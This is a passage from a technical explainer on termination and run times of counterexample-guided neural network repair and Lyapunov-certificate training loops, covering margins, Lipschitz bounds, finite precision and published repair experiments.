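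In the first setting, the fixed margin was smaller than the Lτ that the verifier required. Training stopped improving the metric once the metric met the margin, but the verifier kept rejecting it. The second setting raised the margin to match the verifier's requirement, which led training to produce steeper functions. The computed bound on L rose by a factor of up to 9.9 million, so the required margin kept growing, and no single L covered all the weights the loop visited.

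On the fine grid, successful runs needed a median of two retraining rounds, although the grid has about four million points. The theorem's bound gives almost no information about such runs, as the paper points out. Tying the margin to Lτ may not be what helped, since it showed no advantage over a fixed margin in a matched comparison on the fine grid. With a small neural network as the metric and an even finer grid, 13 of 20 runs ended with a proof, and L grew out of control in the other seven.

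### Finite precision

Computers store numbers with finitely many bits, so the input set is finite in practice. A network with five 32-bit inputs has at most 2¹⁶⁰ possible input vectors, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸. The finite-candidate lemma applies with all of these as candidates, so the loop stops after at most 2¹⁶⁰ + 1 verification calls. The lemma needs no margin or Lipschitz constant.

If t and x are 32-bit numbers and the removal step rounds t down, the endless example stops after roughly 250 rounds, far fewer than the number of 32-bit numbers between 0 and 1, which is about a billion. Each round shrinks t by a third until it falls below the smallest positive 32-bit number, about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, and is rounded to 0, which is a correct repair.

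The lemma requires the verifier to return a storable counterexample whenever the network fails. Most complete verifiers work over the real numbers, so their specification covers inputs that a computer can't store. The worst input might be 1/3, and g might no longer be negative at the rounded point. The removal step would then have nothing to correct, and the verifier would find 1/3 again.

The verifier and the removal step must also compute the same value of g. If training uses 32-bit arithmetic and the verifier uses 64-bit, a stored input can have g = 0 in training and g = −10⁻⁹ in the verifier, which would then return the same counterexample again. A margin larger than the rounding errors solves both problems, so in practice finite precision is more a reason to use a margin than a replacement for one.

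### Rounds and run times in practice

In their repair experiments, Boetius and colleagues used a margin of 10⁻⁴ in SpecRepair's removal step and set no limit on the number of rounds, except in the linear-regression tests. The time limit per case was three hours for the ACAS Xu networks and the digit classifier, and one hour for the smaller networks. The database networks in the table choose which linear model handles a key, and the collision networks predict whether two particles will collide.

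| Networks | Cases | Repaired with optimal verifier | Repaired with early-exit verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 34 | 28 | 34 |
| Digit classifier | 50 | 48 | 50 |
| Database index | 50 | 46 | 46 |
| Particle collision | 100 | 90 | 90 |

The failures on ACAS Xu and the digit classifier were timeouts. On the database and collision networks, some removal steps could not correct all the stored counterexamples. Boetius and colleagues report no unusually high numbers of rounds with either verifier, although the early-exit verifier has no termination guarantee without a margin.

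If L stayed bounded, the margin can explain why no run was endless, but not why the runs were short. With L = 10 and five inputs scaled to the unit cube, a margin of 10⁻⁴ allows 10²⁵ counterexamples. Some other property of these networks must keep the number of rounds low, and the experiments don't identify it. Any run with many slow rounds would also have hit the three-hour limit and could have been counted as a timeout.

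The same experiments included falsifiers, which are programs that search for counterexamples quickly but can't prove that none exist. The margin argument still applies if a complete verifier takes over when the falsifier finds nothing. On the digit classifier, a gradient-based falsifier gave the fastest repair in 70% of cases, and the early-exit verifier alone was fastest in 26%. The falsifier was about ten times faster than the verifier and sometimes found larger violations. On ACAS Xu, the gradient-based falsifier generally found no counterexamples. A second falsifier did find them, but it sometimes increased the number of rounds or slowed the last verification calls.

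Loops that train certificates are a larger source of examples. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes the general method, which trains a network on sampled states and then uses a solver to check it on all states. Hyperlyve trains Lyapunov functions this way. Its loop keeps all counterexamples from earlier rounds and adds new random samples in each round. For counterexamples where the function fails to decrease, it first searches nearby for a worse violation. The loss penalises even points that barely satisfy the conditions, which works like a soft margin.

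The margin argument doesn't apply to this loop, even with an exact removal step. A Lyapunov function made from a ReLU network has a slope that jumps at every kink, so its rate of decrease jumps too and isn't Lipschitz in x. Hyperlyve also checks the conditions to within 10⁻⁶ of the resting point, where the rate of decrease is close to zero, so any margin would have to be tiny.

Still, the loop often finishes quickly. In tests by Yarbrough and colleagues, it produced a proven Lyapunov function for the three-variable Lorenz system in 43 seconds and for a ten-variable epidemic model in 77 seconds. It took 3,194 seconds, close to the one-hour limit, for a robot arm with two joints and a neural controller. These are average times for runs that converged, and they don't show how many rounds the loop needed.

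Their verification times suggest that late rounds can be much slower than early ones. For an early candidate for the robot arm, α,β-CROWN found a first counterexample in 2.6 seconds, and Hyperlyve found 545 in total. For a late candidate, Hyperlyve found only one counterexample, in 13 seconds. α,β-CROWN took 3,160 seconds to find one, and another leading verifier found none within an hour. If violations become rare and small in late rounds, as in the endless example, a margin or tolerance may save time by skipping the slowest rounds.
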